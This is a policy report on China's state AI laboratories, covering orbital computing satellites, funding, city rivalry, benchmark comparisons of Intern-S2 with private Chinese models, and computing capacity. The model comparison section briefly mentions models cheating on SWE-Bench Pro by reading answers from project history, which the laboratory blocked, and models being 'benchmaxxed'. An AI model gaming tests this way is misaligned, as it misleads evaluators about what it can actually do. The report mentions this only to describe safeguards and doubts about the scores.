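The first 12 satellites went into orbit on 14 May 2025 and two more on 24 July 2026, for a total of at least 14. Dai (2026) reports in *活力中国调研行｜把AI送入近地轨道，让算力在星辰间流转* that they carry 20 AI models. The lab wants about 1,000 satellites by 2032, when one would pass over any place on Earth every three minutes.

The practical case for the project is that less than a tenth of the useful data from ordinary satellites reaches the ground. Ground stations are scarce, and each satellite can transmit only while it passes over one. A satellite that analyses its own pictures can send a short answer instead of the pictures. It can also detect when clouds are blocking the view, stop taking pictures and try again later.

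Several tests have worked. In November 2025 a model detected a fire in north-west China during routine imaging and classified it as probable straw burning. In February 2026 three satellites worked together to find open water in a partly frozen landscape, from taking the pictures to sending down the result. According to Dai, a model for detecting gamma-ray bursts, brief flashes from distant explosions, cut the data sent to Earth from hundreds of megabytes a day to tens of kilobytes. Its reported accuracy was 99 per cent. These figures come from the lab and its partners.

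The satellites have little computing power. TRT World's *China's three-body solution* put the total for the first 12 at 5 POPS, or 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The most powerful satellite performs 744 trillion operations per second, well above the average implied by that total. Chip makers usually quote such figures for whole-number arithmetic, in which one Ascend 910 reaches 512 trillion. On that basis, the 12 satellites together had about as much computing power as ten of the 4,096 Ascend 910 accelerators in Cloud Brain II. The planned total of 1,000 POPS would equal about 2,000 accelerators, or half of Cloud Brain II, which Peng Cheng built in 2020.

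Some reports give much higher numbers. Global Times' *Building computing power in space* cites state television as saying that 50 petaflops are in orbit, ten times the total at launch, although no report of a large new launch explains the increase. Xinhua's *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough* (2026) puts the full constellation at 100 quintillion operations per second, 100 times the lab's figure of 1,000 POPS (one quintillion). Xinhua's figure is probably a translation error, because the Chinese expression for a quintillion begins with the word for "hundred".

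The satellites are built to run finished models, which needs far less computing power than training does. The largest models that Xinhua describes in orbit have 8 billion parameters. By February 2026, engineers had linked only six of the satellites to one another. Their lasers carry up to 100 gigabits per second, the same speed as in the Shenzhen–Guizhou example, where two large clusters would spend most of their time waiting. The constellation could give a national project fresh Earth data and experience of running AI with limited power and communication, but it could not help much with training a frontier model.

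### What a national project could use

Peng Cheng's most useful asset may be its long experience with Huawei's Ascend chips. It began to move away from Nvidia in 2019, about three years before the United States restricted exports of the most advanced accelerators to China. Its staff have had to adapt software to Ascend, divide models among thousands of chips and support many users. A project cut off from American hardware would need a lot of people with these skills. But Huawei, which designs the chips, also has such people, so the government could get much of this expertise directly from the company.

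The network would give Peng Cheng a role that companies cannot easily fill, because competitors are unlikely to let one another see how busy their machines are. If the central government decided to requisition computing power, officials could use the laboratory's database to find it. They would probably do better to give the project one or two very large sites than to spread its training over 20 cities. On Gao's timetable, joint computing will not be routine until the early 2030s anyway.

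Zhejiang Lab offers a model for working with companies. It relies on partners for nearly everything that goes into orbit, and it neither builds nor owns satellites. A Chengdu company developed the first satellite platforms, a start-up supplied the lasers, and the chip designer MetaX provided the accelerator for one of the satellites launched in July 2026. Fudan University and the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science developed two of the weather models. Wang says the project would have been impossible without these partners. They had good reasons to join, since each could test its own product in space without giving up a business. A national AGI project would require much more of Alibaba or DeepSeek, which would have to share their best researchers and unpublished methods with their competitors.

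## Who pays for the laboratories, and why do cities compete over them?

Cities and provinces are the main known sponsors of the four laboratories, but no reliable annual budget is known for any of them. Much of the support comes as buildings, machines and political help, which may never appear in a laboratory's own accounts. Having a laboratory in their city can help local leaders' careers, so they have little reason to give one up. Competition between cities makes a merger harder, although the laboratories overlap less than the programmes around them do.

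### What the budgets show

| Laboratory | Known backers | Best available figure | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAAI | City of Beijing | At least 50 million yuan a year for scientists, 2019–2021 | Announced plan for one programme |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | City of Shanghai | 5–8 billion yuan a year | Estimate with no source |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | Guangdong province and Shenzhen | Unknown share of 31.8 billion yuan for five facilities | Official total with no breakdown |
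| Zhejiang Lab | Zhejiang province, Zhejiang University and Alibaba | None | Official notice names the backers but gives no sum |

The firmest figure covers Peng Cheng's Cloud Brain and four other large research facilities. The Shenzhen Audit Bureau's annual audit report, *深圳市2024年度本级预算执行和其他财政收支审计工作报告* (2025), puts total investment in the five facilities and related projects at 31.8 billion yuan. The others include an X-ray laser, a materials research platform and an upgrade to the city's supercomputing centre. Their costs may differ widely, so an equal share of about 6.4 billion yuan is not a reliable estimate for Cloud Brain. The total also covers several years of construction, so it is not an annual budget.

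The Shenzhen Finance Bureau's draft city budget for 2026 (*深圳市2026年本级政府预算（草案）*) sets aside 37 billion yuan for science and technology, 5 per cent more than in 2025 and about 17 per cent of the city government's own general spending. The draft gives priority to "national strategic" research institutions, a category Peng Cheng claims to belong to, but has no separate line for the laboratory.

Beijing's accounts are no more specific about BAAI. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission sets up and manages new-type research institutions. Its *2026年度部门预算信息公开* lists total planned spending of 10.3 billion yuan, up 8.9 per cent from the initial 2025 budget. The commission attributes the increase partly to more support for new-type institutions, but also to basic research grants, drug manufacturing and the commercial use of research, so BAAI cannot account for all of it. The amount BAAI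 receives through the commission must be far less than the 10.3 billion yuan total.

According to Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019), BAAI planned to support 100 scientists a year until 2021 with more than 500,000 yuan a year each, or at least 50 million yuan a year in total. If each year's group was new and earlier groups kept their grants, the annual cost would have reached at least 150 million yuan by 2021. Neither amount includes computing, buildings or BAAI's own staff.

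The figure for Shanghai AI Laboratory is the largest and the least reliable. LabIndex, the unsigned web directory, estimates the annual budget at 5–8 billion yuan. It cites no source, and no known official document supports the range. Shanghai's published department budgets would be the best place to look for one. The directory is wrong or out of date on at least one point, since it names Yu Qiao as director instead of Zhou Bowen.

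LabIndex also claims that a "Shanghai AI Pilot Fund" heavily subsidises the laboratory. The city does have a 10-billion-yuan pilot fund of funds for the AI industry, according to an article from the state magazine Outlook Weekly in Fudan University's *Governance Events* (2026). A fund of funds normally invests in other funds, which then buy shares in companies. If this one paid the laboratory's whole supposed budget of 5–8 billion yuan, it would run out within two years. That budget figure is best treated as a guess. It is possible for a laboratory that trains large models, but it would equal half to three-quarters of the total that Beijing's science commission plans to spend.

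Zhejiang Lab's finances are the most obscure. Zhejiang Provincial Government's *关于成立之江实验室的通知* (2017), the founding notice, describes the lab as a new-type research institution with mixed ownership but does not specify how much each of its three backers would pay. Alibaba could have afforded a large share. *Zhejiang province pledges billions to drive tech*, in the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post, reported that in the lab's early years the company expected to invest US$15 billion in research over three years. It is not known how much of this money reached the lab.

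None of these documents separates central grants from local money or from a laboratory's own income. Peng Cheng probably receives some central funds as part of the national laboratory system. BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory give away most of their models, so sales are unlikely to cover much of their spending.

### How a city supports a laboratory

A city can pay for a laboratory without giving it much cash. It can provide the land, building and computer while a state-owned company remains their legal owner. Shenzhen's 2026 budget, for example, puts 200 million yuan into one city company for research facilities in Guangming Science City, the district where it concentrates such projects, and 200 million yuan into another to combine supercomputing with AI computing. Researchers may benefit from both investments even if none of the money goes through their institute.

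This arrangement can leave it unclear who owns a machine and who pays to run it. Shenzhen's auditors found that the city had not promptly settled the rules on financing, asset transfers and operating subsidies for its large research facilities. Anyone who wanted to move Cloud Brain into a national AGI project would have to sort out these questions first. The project would also need an operating budget, since a training cluster needs electricity and repairs long after the city has paid for the chips.

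Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology specialist at the Asia Society Policy Institute, writes in his part of the report with colleagues that local governments offer AI developers office space, faster logistics, and a limited amount of computing and telecommunications capacity. They also arrange access to city and provincial leaders, which developers often value most. A senior official can get several departments to deal with a problem that a single department would ignore. Zhejiang called for this kind of help in its new lab's founding notice, telling provincial departments and every city and county government to support the lab with policies, construction and research resources.

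Computing vouchers are a newer tool, aimed mainly at companies. *How Shanghai is pairing policy and clustering to scale artificial intelligence*, Fan's article for the Chinese news outlet Jiemian, reports that Shanghai planned to issue 1 billion yuan in vouchers for computing, model use and data. The vouchers cover between 30 and 100 per cent of the cost. The Outlook Weekly article gives the 1 billion yuan as an annual amount and adds that companies can use the computing power first and pay later.

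Vouchers matter much more to a small company than to a frontier developer. If Shanghai divided a year's vouchers equally among 200 companies, each would get 5 million yuan. StepFun, a large-model company in the city, raised more than 5 billion yuan in a single funding round in January 2026.

Governments can also help with staffing. Traditional public institutions depend on hiring quotas, which limit how many permanent state posts they may fill. Quotas matter less to new-type institutions, whose hiring rules are more flexible, so housing and research grants are more useful incentives for them.

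### Why local leaders want their own

Graylin says regional leaders are judged on four measures: jobs, growth in business and the tax base, innovation, and social stability. In his view, every local AI policy can be traced to these measures.

A laboratory helps a city most with innovation. It produces models and papers that the city can announce as its own achievements. Officials in Shanghai already count the generative AI services registered there, which rose from 150 to 157 in just over half a month in spring 2026. A laboratory directly creates only a modest number of jobs, and a non-profit that publishes its models brings in little tax. Companies anywhere can download the results without opening an office in the city.

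Local leaders therefore have a reason to build an industry around the laboratory. When Shanghai's acting mayor unveiled Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2020, the ceremony also included investment deals worth more than 30 billion yuan, according to He. The deals covered eight AI investment funds and 36 industrial projects from companies such as Baidu and Huawei. The city presented the deals and the laboratory as parts of one plan, although the money was not for the laboratory. By 2025, Shanghai's 394 larger AI companies had a combined output of more than 637 billion yuan, which counts for much more on the first two measures than the laboratory's payroll.

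Concern for social stability is probably a reason to keep existing laboratories open, because closing one or forcing it to move would put jobs at risk and embarrass the officials who had promoted it. If BAAI moved to Shanghai as part of a merger, Beijing would lose researchers and future announcements, and the city's leaders would get little credit for whatever the merged laboratory built.

The central leadership encourages cities to try to lead in AI. Xi Jinping visited Shanghai's main incubator for large-model companies in April 2025 and urged the city to be first in every aspect of AI development and governance, as an example to other regions. This gave officials elsewhere good reason to copy Shanghai's methods.

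### Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou

| City | Programme | Announced size | Direct beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Investment fund for AI and robotics | Up to 100 billion yuan over as long as 15 years | Research and industrial projects |
| Shanghai | Foundation Model Innovation Center | More than 200 or more than 500 companies, depending on the source | Large-model companies and their suppliers |
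| Shenzhen | Expansion of computing power | More than 150 exaflops by 2030 | Computing users and chip makers |
| Hangzhou | Provincial laboratories | Four laboratories, announced in 2020 | Research institutes |

The city of Beijing launched its fund in February 2025. Dou reports in *Beijing to Invest up to USD13.7 Billion in AI and Robotics Startups* that officials wanted it to draw private capital into research and industrial projects. Its announced maximum is larger than the 60 billion yuan reported for the national AI fund. Spread evenly over 15 years, it would provide at most 6.7 billion yuan a year, and not all of that would be public money.

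The Foundation Model Innovation Center opened in Shanghai's Xuhui District in August 2023. Infinigence AI, which makes computing infrastructure for AI, had seven employees when it moved in and more than 200 two years later. Its chief executive, Xia Lixue, told Fan that being close to engineers, suppliers and computing power had helped more than any single subsidy. Fan says the centre has attracted more than 500 companies, while the Outlook Weekly article says more than 200 are based there. The larger number may include companies that have left or never had an office there.

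Shenzhen has concentrated on computing power. *深圳：推動集昇騰軟硬件生態和標準規範於一體「中國人工智能體系」出海* (2026), from the Hong Kong financial news service etnet, describes a city plan to have more than 150 exaflops available by 2030. An exaflop is 1,000 petaflops, so this equals about 150 machines the size of Cloud Brain II if the city measures capacity the same way. Shenzhen also wants to improve Huawei's Ascend chips and sell a complete Chinese AI system abroad, including software and technical standards. Huawei is based in Shenzhen, so the plan supports a major local employer as well as researchers.

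Hangzhou is the hardest to compare because its best-documented programme is older and belongs to Zhejiang province. The Hangzhou Municipal Government lists the four laboratories as the Intelligent Science and Technology, Liangzhu, Westlake and Lakeside labs. The province wanted them to bring together large facilities and specialists in fields such as the internet, health and new materials. It also aimed to raise research spending to 3 per cent of the provincial economy by 2022; the national figure was about 2.2 per cent when it set that goal.

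### What is duplicated?

The clearest overlap is in AI for science. Beijing has a plan for 2025–2027 that Science and Technology Daily's *Beijing Releases Policy for AI-powered Research* (2025) calls China's first local policy devoted to the subject. Shanghai is trying to become the national centre for this work through Shanghai AI Laboratory's AGI4S programme. Zhejiang Lab also aims to develop scientific models.

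Shanghai has two city-backed AI institutes. The city and Fudan University founded the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science in 2023, three years after Shanghai AI Laboratory opened. The Shanghai government's *SAIS builds AI-for-science ecosystem in Shanghai* (2026) describes the academy's research platform, NovaInspire, as having more than 400 scientific models and tools, 500 million papers and patent records, and an AI agent that divides a research project into tasks. Shanghai AI Laboratory offers its own research platform, Duanyan, and a separate database of more than 25 million processed papers. The two institutes may serve different users, but each has to build and maintain similar software.

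Computing platforms overlap as well. Shanghai runs a system that distributes jobs among machines with a combined capacity of 140,000 "P", or 140 exaflops if the unit is a petaflop. Peng Cheng is building its China Computing Network to do something similar nationwide. Shenzhen's target for 2030 is slightly above Shanghai's present total, though the cities may count different chips or measure speed at different numerical precisions.

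The laboratories are best known for different kinds of work. BAAI builds models that predict images and physical events, Shanghai AI Laboratory adapts Alibaba's language models to science, Peng Cheng runs computing infrastructure, and Zhejiang Lab puts small models on satellites. Competition between cities may explain some of this variety, since a city gets little credit for building what others already have.

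### Does the rivalry waste chips or spread the bets?

The argument that competition between cities is wasteful is most convincing for computing power. If each city buys its own chips, China may have enough in total to train a frontier model but too few in any one place, because distant clusters are hard to combine for one large training run.

Shenzhen's audit contains direct evidence of waste, though the auditors link none of the faults to Cloud Brain. One research facility stood unused for 21 months after passing its final inspection. From 2022 to 2024, only 48 organisations and 15 individuals made bookings through the city's online system for sharing large facilities and scientific instruments. The auditors also found that the city's system for handling special grants was poor at detecting repeated applications for the same project. If one city struggles to spot duplication in its own programmes,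 officials in Beijing will find it harder still to spot it across the country.

The opposite argument is that nobody knows which method will lead to AGI, so it is safer to try several. Suppose *n* laboratories work on separate ideas, and each has a probability *p* of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If four laboratories each had an independent 12 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 40 per cent. Splitting the resources would then be as good as putting everything into one project with a 40 per cent chance. If a quarter of the chips gave each laboratory less than a 12 per cent chance, the single project would be better. These numbers are only illustrative, but the disagreement depends on how much computing power a successful method needs. A method that works at a small scale can benefit from many attempts, whereas one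 that needs a huge cluster may have no chance if the chips are divided.

The formula also assumes that the laboratories fail independently. Four teams that follow the same published methods on the same kind of chip would tend to succeed or fail together. The present laboratories differ enough to provide some variety in research. But this variety makes it harder for the central government to choose which one should build AGI, because no common test compares work on satellites with work on mathematical proofs. Competition among private developers is more useful for making that choice, because they release similar models that can be compared directly.

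### What rivalry does to consolidation

The central government chooses which laboratories gain national status, but Zhejiang Lab has survived without being chosen. Its founding notice set the goal of becoming the national laboratory for "network information". Peng Cheng, founded a year later, works in the same field and became part of the national laboratory system, while Zhejiang Lab is still a provincial institution. It is not publicly known whether central officials compared the two directly. Zhejiang Lab remained separate from Peng Cheng, kept its local sponsors and later found a new speciality in space.

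Private developers have less protection than the laboratories. Graylin reports that more than 100 models were shown at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2025 and that the number had fallen sharply by 2026, although regional champions remained. Companies that run out of customers and investors have to close or sell, although some have local governments as shareholders. A laboratory can survive as long as its city is willing to pay. That willingness may weaken. Shenzhen expects tight finances in 2026 and intends to limit public spending in fields where companies can compete, but it has promised to protect science.

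Central ministries do work with individual cities. In 2024 the Ministry of Education and Shanghai jointly set up a new institution, the Shanghai Innovation Institute, to train doctoral students, and gave it its own large-scale computing and full control over how it spends its funds. Peng Cheng's network gives central officials information about local computing centres but no control over them. Rival regions also cooperate without an obvious central order. For example, Zhejiang Lab's satellites carry a weather model from the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science. In these cases, central officials did not make any of the four laboratories share its chips or research staff with another.

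A merger would be easier if the cities had less to lose. The central government could leave the buildings and most of the jobs where they are, and take control of only the research plan and the largest clusters. It could also change how it judges local leaders, so that officials in Beijing and Shanghai would both get credit for a model their researchers built together. Neither step would solve the problem of computing power, because most cities would still have to give up their best chips to a single site.

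## How do the state laboratories' models compare with those of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot?

Private companies build China's strongest general-purpose models. Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern-S2 is the only recent state model that competes with them on a broad range of tasks. By the laboratory's own measurements, Intern-S2 in August 2026 roughly matched a model DeepSeek had released in April. It is far ahead on some specialised science tests, but it has no known independent score. Developers also use the companies' models much more.

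### The newest models on each side

Two evaluators provide most of the independent results. Artificial Analysis, an American benchmarking firm, combines about ten tests of knowledge, coding, science and office work into one Intelligence Index. Arena shows people two anonymous answers to the same request and ranks the models by their votes.

| Model and developer | Released | Total / active parameters | Weights | Independent result |
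|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2, Shanghai AI Laboratory | September 2026 | 397 billion / probably 17 billion | Open | None known |
| Intern-S1-Pro, Shanghai AI Laboratory | February 2026 | About 1 trillion / 22 billion | Open | None known |
| Physis-v0.1, BAAI | June 2026 | – | – | None known |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 (preview), August 2026 (official) | 1.6 trillion / – | Open (preview) | 53 on the August Intelligence Index |
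| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 2026, updated in October | 552 billion / 16 billion | Open | 45 on the October Intelligence Index |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion / – | Open | First in Arena's front-end coding ranking at launch |
| Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion / 95 billion | Release announced | Top Chinese text model on Arena at launch |
| Qwen4-Max, Alibaba | November 2026 | 2.4 trillion / 71 billion | Closed | Sixth on Arena's coding ranking, according to Alibaba |

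The active-parameter count given for Intern-S2 is that of the Qwen3.5 model of the same size, which Intern-S2 was probably built on. Physis predicts physical scenes, so tests of language models do not apply to it. Peng Cheng Laboratory and Zhejiang Lab have no current general model to compare.

The companies' entries in the table will soon be out of date. Moonshot has already followed K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In early November, Kuai Keji (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, reported that DeepSeek seemed to be quietly testing V4.1 Pro on its public service. An outside developer had found that the service passed 32 of his 50 private test tasks, up from 24 for the August version. DeepSeek had not confirmed the change.

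Intelligence Index scores are comparable only within one version of the index. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the preview of V4 Pro 44 points. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek launches V4 Pro at prices up to 14 times higher* reports a score of 53 for the official August release. The evaluator then changed the index, which lowered V4 Pro's score by more than 13 points. 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026) reports that V4.1 Flash overtook it with 40 points a month after the official release. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* gives the October update of the Flash model 45 points.

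These scores don't track model size either. V4.1 Flash is about a third the size of V4 Pro. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted in August that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B had scored 52, one point below V4 Pro, which is about 60 times as large.

Kimi K3 is the clearest case of a Chinese model beating American ones in an outside ranking. According to Global Times, it scored 1,679 in Arena's front-end coding contest, in which models build web pages and other interfaces. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1,631. Arena's scale works like a chess rating, so the expected share of votes for the higher-rated model is

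p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the difference between the scores. A lead of 48 points gives about 57 per cent, which is a modest advantage. Moonshot itself said that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

Daily Sabah, a Turkish newspaper, reported that Qwen3.8-Max became the highest-ranked Chinese text model on Arena soon after its launch, behind four Anthropic models. It came second in the world at interpreting images. The evidence for its successor, Qwen4-Max, is weaker so far. Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model* gives its score on a coding test as 75.7, ahead of 75.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2 for Claude Opus 5.5. Alibaba ran the test itself, and such small differences could easily disappear in an independent test.

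### What the missing Intern scores mean

Outsiders could test the Intern models because the laboratory publishes the weights. The European Open Source AI Index confirms in its entry *Intern-S1* that the weights of Intern-S1-Pro are public, though it found no information on the training data. Artificial Analysis also tests models from little-known companies. In August it scored an unfinished model from Agnes AI in Singapore (*Agnes AI's Agnes 2.5 Pro Beta scores 49*, 2026).

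Agnes's models are easy to test because they are available through a free online service. Without a similar service, anyone evaluating a very large model has to find the hardware to run it. According to the *Intern-S1-Pro* model card, running a trillion-parameter model is challenging. In the Nvidia forum thread *internlm/Intern-S2-Preview-397B about Claude Opus-4.8, GPT-5.5 performance*, one developer wanted to try the 397-billion-parameter model but could not find a version compressed enough to run on two of Nvidia's small desktop machines. The developer also hoped the model was not just "benchmaxxed", meaning tuned to do well on benchmarks.

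The smaller Intern-S2-Preview, which has about 36 billion parameters, has no score, and hardware is a poor explanation. One Nvidia H200 accelerator is enough to run it, according to *Intern-S2-Preview*, a setup guide from the makers of the vLLM software. The missing score suggests that few outsiders have been curious about the model.

Almost every test result for these models therefore comes from their developer, though none of this shows that the models are weak. The laboratory tested Intern-S1-Pro with OpenCompass, its own evaluation platform. The software may be fair, but the laboratory chose the tests, the rival models and the settings.

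Intern-S2's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual recall, depends on which DeepSeek score is used. In its report on Intern-S2, the laboratory lists 69.9 for its own model and 46.6 for DeepSeek's, a lead of 23 points. DeepSeek had reported 57.9 in April for the model's most intensive reasoning mode, according to Mint's *DeepSeek is back*, which would reduce the lead to 12 points. The laboratory may have used a weaker DeepSeek setting, since both sets of results give Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the same score, 75.6.

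### General work and science

The laboratory's technical report, *Intern-S2-Preview*, still gives the most useful comparison because it covers both kinds of task. The table shows some of the results. All are percentages or points out of 100, and higher is better.

| Test | Task | Intern-S2 | Qwen3.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2.7-Code | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 67.4 | 51.3 | 64.0 | 66.3 | 77.9 |
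| SWE-Bench Pro | Long software tasks | 61.6 | 43.6 | 55.4 | 57.6 | 62.1 |
| WildClawBench | Long everyday agent tasks | 44.7 | 34.5 | 43.7 | 46.9 | 54.2 |
| HMMT 2026 | Competition mathematics | 91.6 | 87.9 | 91.8 | 90.3 | 92.5 |
| Biology-Instructions | DNA, RNA and protein data | 56.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| MP20 | Crystal structures | 67.9 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 8.4 | 1.5 |
| SciCode | Programming for research | 49.1 | 46.4 | 47.5 | 43.5 | 52.0 |
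| ResearchClawBench | Whole research projects | 18.4 | 15.9 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 23.4 |

Intern-S2 did better on general agent tests than the laboratory's reputation as a science specialist would suggest. Of the five such tests in the full report, it beat DeepSeek V4 Pro on all five and Kimi K2.7-Code on three. It also scored 10 to 18 points higher than Qwen3.5, the Alibaba model it was built on, so the laboratory's own training seems to have added a lot of general ability.

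Much of that training used software tasks like those in the tests, so the gains may be smaller on other kinds of work. The laboratory did guard against cheating on SWE-Bench Pro, as it had in training, by blocking access to answers in the projects' history. Another reason for caution is that the report compared Intern-S2 with its rivals' previous generation of models. Moonshot had already released K3 when the report came out in August, and DeepSeek and Alibaba released new flagships that month.

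Zhipu's GLM-5.2 beat Intern-S2 on all five general agent tests, by less than a point on the two software tests and by about 10 points on Terminal-Bench and WildClawBench. Claude Opus 4.8 beat Intern-S2 by a wider margin than GLM-5.2 did on most of the five.

In science, the pattern depends on the kind of task. Biology-Instructions has 21 tasks, such as predicting a protein's stability from its sequence or whether a stretch of DNA increases a gene's activity. In MP20, the task is to predict the positions of the atoms in a crystal, given only its chemical composition. A general model has probably seen few such questions with answers in the required form, and its broad knowledge helps much less than training on many similar examples. MP20 comes with 27,136 training samples, so a model trained on them would have a very large advantage.

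Intern-S2's lead shrinks when a task requires reasoning about something new. MolecularIQ tests whether models can count, locate or build features of molecules, using test molecules that are separate from the training ones. Intern-S2 scored 61.5 and GLM-5.2 60.9, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 76.4. On SFE, a test of questions about scientific images, Intern-S2 did slightly worse than Qwen3.5.

The lead disappears when the model has to do a scientist's job from start to finish. ResearchClawBench gives an agent the raw data behind a published paper and some related literature, but not the paper itself. The agent has to plan the analysis, write and run the code, and produce a report, which graders compare with the original paper using criteria written by experts. GLM-5.2 did best, although Zhipu did not design it mainly for science. Most of the work is programming, using tools and recovering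 from mistakes, and a model that knows more about proteins can still fail at any of these.

A specialist model can therefore lead by a wide margin on a science test and still be the worse general model. Suppose an index gives equal weight to ten tests. A 50-point lead on one test adds 5 points to the model's average, but trailing by 10 points on each of the other nine subtracts 9, so its average is 4 points lower than its rival's. The Intelligence Index includes SciCode, but the October version had nothing like Biology-Instructions or MP20, so the laboratory's biggest advantages would not have raised its score.

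BAAI has no recent language model near the frontier to put through such tests.

### How many months behind?

One way to measure the lag is to find when a private Chinese model first reached a state model's score. Intern-S2 has no independent score, so the estimate relies on the developers' own figures and is rough.

DeepSeek released the preview of V4 Pro in April 2026. It already matched Intern-S2 on competition mathematics, so the laboratory was four months behind on that measure, counting to its August report, or five, counting to the September release. On the general agent tests, Intern-S2 scored between half a point and 9 points higher than the preview, but DeepSeek had clearly caught up by 13 August. Global Times' *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro model with stronger AI agent capabilities* gives the official version's Terminal-Bench score as 87.9, about 20 points above Intern-S2's. DeepSeek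 may have used a different version of the test, but that probably does not explain the whole gap, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores on versions 2.0 and 2.1 differ by only about 5 points.

The lag behind DeepSeek is thus zero to five months, depending on the task, with the upper end more likely for general work. If Intern-S2 scored just a few points lower in outside tests, it would be about level with the April preview. GLM-5.2 had overtaken Intern-S2 on every agent test before the August report, so Intern-S2 was behind the private companies as a group even where it was ahead of DeepSeek.

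The five-month gap is short, but it grows until the laboratory releases another model. At the start of December 2026, Intern-S2 was still its newest general model, while Alibaba and Moonshot had each released another flagship. Anyone who had to rely on a state laboratory's model then was using something close to what DeepSeek had offered more than seven months earlier.

The estimate also covers only the finished model. Alibaba did most of the pre-training, and the laboratory could not have kept so close without that help, which is becoming less certain. The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in challenge to US rivals* reports that Alibaba is keeping the weights of Qwen4-Max private and will publish only smaller models from the series. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* adds that Alibaba had given no sizes or release dates for them.

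### Who uses the models

Developers' choices offer a way to compare models without relying on benchmarks. Developers can use OpenRouter, an online service, to send requests to models from many companies. According to Global Times, eight of its ten most-used models in one week in early August 2026 were Chinese, and all eight came from companies rather than state laboratories. Those eight models handled 29.55 trillion tokens, about 87 per cent of the total for the top ten. DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked first with 7.22 trillion.

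The figures exclude people who run a model on their own machines or use a company's own app, and they favour cheap models. Artificial Analysis put the average cost per test at 3 cents for V4 Flash, 86 cents for Kimi K3 and $3.15 for Claude Fable 5, Daily Sabah reported. DeepSeek has since tried to make long agent jobs cheaper too. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (Franzen, 2026) explains that an agent keeps rereading the same files and instructions, and that DeepSeek charges very little for text its system has recently processed. A laboratory that gives away its models has less reason to compete for this traffic. A scientist who uses Intern-S2 to study proteins may generate few tokens but get a lot of value from them.

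An open state model's best showing should be in downloads. The Hugging Face page for Intern-S1-Pro recorded 290,917 in a month in mid-2026, but people are unlikely to have made that many complete copies. Even at one byte per parameter, each copy would take up about 900 gigabytes, and all of them together more than 260 petabytes. As with BAAI's downloads, many were probably automated requests. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded open-weight family in the world, according to The Business Times.

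Derived models, which other developers make by training an existing model further, are a better sign of influence because they take real effort. The best-documented cases are Intern-S1 and the small Intern-S2-Preview, which Shanghai AI Laboratory built on Alibaba's Qwen models. There is no comparable case of DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot basing a flagship on a state laboratory's model.

State media also treat model releases mainly as company news. Xinhua's review of AI in November 2026 named Alibaba, Zhipu and Baidu as the Chinese developers with new models and mentioned none of the four laboratories. The review covers only one month, and Shanghai AI Laboratory had been in the news in October for the Ghys proof.

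### Is the comparison fair?

The state laboratories could argue that they are not trying to build the best general model, and three of the four now mainly do other work. *Towards AI4S 2.0*, an announcement of Intern-S1-Pro, presents that model as a foundation for AI in science. On this view, ranking the laboratories against Moonshot means judging them on work that is not their main aim.

That is a good defence of the laboratories as research institutions. If Intern-S2 helps materials scientists find useful crystals, it does not matter to them that GLM-5.2 is better at fixing software. It may also make sense for a publicly funded laboratory to leave general models to companies that already give good ones away.

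But Shanghai AI Laboratory describes its own work somewhat differently. *Intern-S1* lists a further step toward AGI among its aims. In InternLM's Chinese model card, *Intern-S2-Preview-397B*, the laboratory claims leading general reasoning among open models and presents general-purpose agents as one of the model's main strengths. It also published its scores alongside those of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu.

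The defence also matters less for a national AGI project, which would need the general ability that the laboratories say they have not pursued. Alibaba has made AGI its primary goal, and its engineers have been working through the problems of very large general models over successive releases. The laboratories' results cannot show whether they chose not to compete or were unable to, but either way their staff would start the project with less of that experience.

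## How much computing power could the laboratories use?

Peng Cheng Laboratory's working machine, Cloud Brain II, would need about a year and a half to train a model the size of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. State clusters in Beijing, Shenzhen and Zhengzhou could train one in weeks or months, but other users already occupy much of that capacity. China had 2,185 exaflops of AI computing power at the end of June 2026, most of it in machines that no state laboratory controls. Leading private developers reportedly still train their largest models on Nvidia chips outside China, though some companies have begun to train on Huawei chips.

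### What they own, what they can book, and the national total

China's national intelligent computing capacity, as counted by the industry ministry, grew by 177 per cent in a year to 2,185 exaflops (Lin and Zhang, *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS*, 2026). By the end of September it had reached 2,592 exaflops (WAM, the Emirates news agency, *China's digital industry revenue rises 14.8%*, 2026). The ministry's target for 2030 is 9,800 exaflops (Exame, *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030*, 2026).

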